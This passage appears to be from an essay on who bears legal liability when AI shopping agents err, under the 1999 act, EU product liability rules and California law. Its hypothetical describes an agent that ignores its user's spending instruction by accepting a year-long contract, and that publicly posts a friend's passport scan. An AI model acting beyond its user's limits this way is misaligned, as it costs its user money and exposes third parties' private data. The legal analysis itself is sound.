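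The official commentary on the 1999 act treats a program as a tool and generally holds whoever uses it responsible for the results. The Ninth Circuit also called Comet a tool when it decided who "accesses" Amazon. But the commentary was written with fairly predictable programs in mind, such as an automatic ordering system. It recognizes that later programs might act autonomously and leaves courts to deal with them. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned, still treats it as uncertain whether an AI agent can bind its user to a website's terms.

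A user can't rely on the rules about mistakes either. The 1999 act lets a person undo an error made while dealing with a shop's automated system if the system gave no chance to correct it and the person promptly reports it and gives up any benefit. That protects someone who types 11 instead of 1, but it may not protect a user whose own agent enters the wrong number.

### The EU's new product liability rules

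The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the provider of a model used in another company's agent.

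EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies only to products placed on the market after that date, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. Companies may dispute which directive applies to a cloud agent they launched earlier and have changed substantially since.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. If a company's agent wiped a family's photographs, the family could have a claim. Financial loss or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so OpenClaw's volunteers would probably not be liable, but a company that sold a product built on OpenClaw could be.

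The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. People who lose money through an agent's mistake therefore still depend mainly on contract law and national rules on fault.

### An unwanted contract and a leaked passport

Suppose Elena, who lives in California, asks her shopping agent to buy one month's membership of a travel service for no more than 30 dollars. She has given it standing permission to make purchases under 50 dollars. The agent picks a plan advertised at 30 dollars a month and accepts terms that commit her to a full year, so she owes 360 dollars instead of 30.

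The agent also has trouble with the registration form and asks for help on the travel service's public forum. It attaches the wrong file from her email, a scan of her friend Tom's passport. A stranger uses the scan to open a credit account, and Tom spends 900 dollars sorting out the damage.

| Possible defendant | The yearly contract | The leaked passport |
|---|---|---|
| Elena, the user | The travel service can demand the other $330 | Tom can argue that she was careless with his document |
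| The agent provider | Elena can argue that it broke its contract with her or misled her about the agent | Tom can sue for negligence or poor data security |
| The model provider | Elena has a weak claim, as she probably has no contract with it | Tom can sue for negligence if he can show that the model was at fault |
| The travel service, which is the site operator | Elena can argue that it hid the length of the contract | Federal law generally protects it from liability for what users post |

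The travel service has a fairly strong claim against Elena because the order came through her account and the service could not have known that she wanted only one month. Her position is stronger if the service's page made the commitment hard to find. If the plan renews automatically, federal law requires the seller to disclose the important terms clearly and get the customer's express informed consent before charging her. It is doubtful whether an agent can give informed consent to terms its user has never seen.

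Elena can try to recover the extra 330 dollars from the agent provider, since its agent ignored a clear instruction. Her best option is a contract claim, or a consumer protection claim if the provider advertised that the agent would keep to her limits. Product liability is unlikely to help in California, because American courts generally don't use it to compensate purely financial losses. She would have an easier solution in the EU, where consumers can usually withdraw from an online contract within 14 days without giving a reason.

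Tom's claim is harder to predict. California's general rule, quoted in another California Legislature analysis of AB 316, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Tom could argue that Elena should not have let an agent search an inbox containing his passport. AB 316 applies to her as well as to the companies because she "used" the AI, so she can't defend herself by saying it acted on its own. But she could argue that an ordinary user would not have expected this.

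Courts are often reluctant to award compensation for negligence that causes only financial loss. Tom might do better under California's privacy law. When a business's poor security exposes certain data, including passport numbers, the law lets people claim a fixed sum or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The law covers larger businesses, so it wouldn't apply to Elena. Tom would still have to show that the leak resulted from inadequate security at the agent provider.

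If Tom won a negligence case, California's rules on shared fault would generally let him collect his full financial loss from any defendant at fault. If a jury put 20% of the blame on Elena and 80% on the agent provider, Tom could still demand all $900 from her, and she would have to recover $720 from the provider. In practice he would probably pursue the company, which can pay more easily.

### What terms of service can shift

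Terms of service can shift much of this risk between the companies and Elena. The agent provider can limit how much it owes her, disclaim promises about the agent's accuracy and require her to use private arbitration instead of a court. It can also require an indemnity, a promise that she will repay the provider if someone else sues over her use of the agent. If a court enforced that promise, Elena could have to pay the provider's share of Tom's loss as well as her own. The model provider can require a similar promise from the agent provider.

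None of these terms bind Tom, who never agreed to them. They also can't stop a state from enforcing its laws, as California is doing against OpenAI, and they can't remove every right Elena has. A company in California can't use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or deliberate harm. The EU directive bars manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability under it, and Regulation E similarly restricts what American banks can put in their terms.

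Melcher and colleagues advise agent providers to have agents pause and show users a website's terms before accepting them, or at least record the terms and show them afterwards. In Elena's case, only a pause would have prevented the loss. A record shown the next day would have helped her cancel sooner, but the travel service might also have used it to prove what her agent had accepted.

### Whether the account holder should pay

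The case for making the user pay starts with the fact that Elena picked the agent, set its spending limit and connected her email. Only she knew whether a year's membership would have satisfied her. Employers answer for mistakes their staff make at work, even when the staff were given the right instructions, and Elena, like an employer, benefits when her agent does the job well. If providers covered every loss, users would have less reason to give clear instructions or keep other people's documents out of an agent's reach.

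Shops also need a rule they can rely on. If customers could cancel any order by blaming their agents, dishonest ones would, and more shops would follow Amazon in blocking agents. So it makes sense to treat the account holder as the buyer.

That doesn't mean Elena should bear the final loss. The agent provider wrote the harness and decided that a 30-dollar charge could go through without showing her the length of the contract. The provider can also study thousands of similar mistakes, while Elena sees only her own. She couldn't easily have chosen a more careful provider, because most publish too little about safety. An approval prompt would have helped only if it had mentioned the one-year term and she had read it.

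A provider has more reason to prevent an agent's mistakes if it has to pay for them. Suppose a million people each make ten purchases a year through the agent, and one purchase in 10,000 results in an unwanted contract that costs 330 dollars. The losses come to 330,000 dollars a year, or an average of 33 cents per user. A check that catches nine out of ten mistakes would save 297,000 dollars a year, so a provider that pays for the mistakes has a clear reason to add it if it costs 100,000 dollars a year. If users pay instead, no individual can build the check, and few will change agents to save 30 cents a year.

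The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party who can avoid an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". When an agent misreads a contract, that party is usually the agent provider. It is the user if she gave a vague instruction or changed the harness herself, the travel service if it hid the commitment in small print, and the model provider if the same fault appears in many companies' agents. OpenAI was the agent provider, the model provider and the user in the Hugging Face attack, so the argument for developer liability is strongest there.

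Developer liability has drawbacks too. Providers would charge more, refuse useful tasks that carry some risk and perhaps reject users they considered careless. Large companies could absorb the claims more easily than small ones, which would strengthen their market position. When someone runs OpenClaw at home, the model provider would face the claims even though it can't see how the user has set up the harness.

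Strict liability would make a company pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Florida sued over ChatGPT in June, claiming strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability for those who deploy agents as an open question. They warn that it could discourage people from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. A law would also need to define "deploy" carefully, because a poor definition could make Elena strictly liable instead of the company that designed her agent.

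A fairer rule would hold Elena to her contract with the travel service but require the agent provider to reimburse her, up to the purchase price, when its agent departs from a clear instruction. The cap would make the cost predictable enough to insure. The provider would also have to keep a record of her original instruction.

Tom should be able to claim from the agent provider first, because he had no say in how anyone used the agent and the provider is more likely than Elena to have insurance. The agent provider could then recover a share from Elena if she had ignored a specific warning, or from the model provider if tests showed that the model was at fault. Insurers would probably charge more for agents that can read a whole inbox, which would give providers a reason to limit that access.
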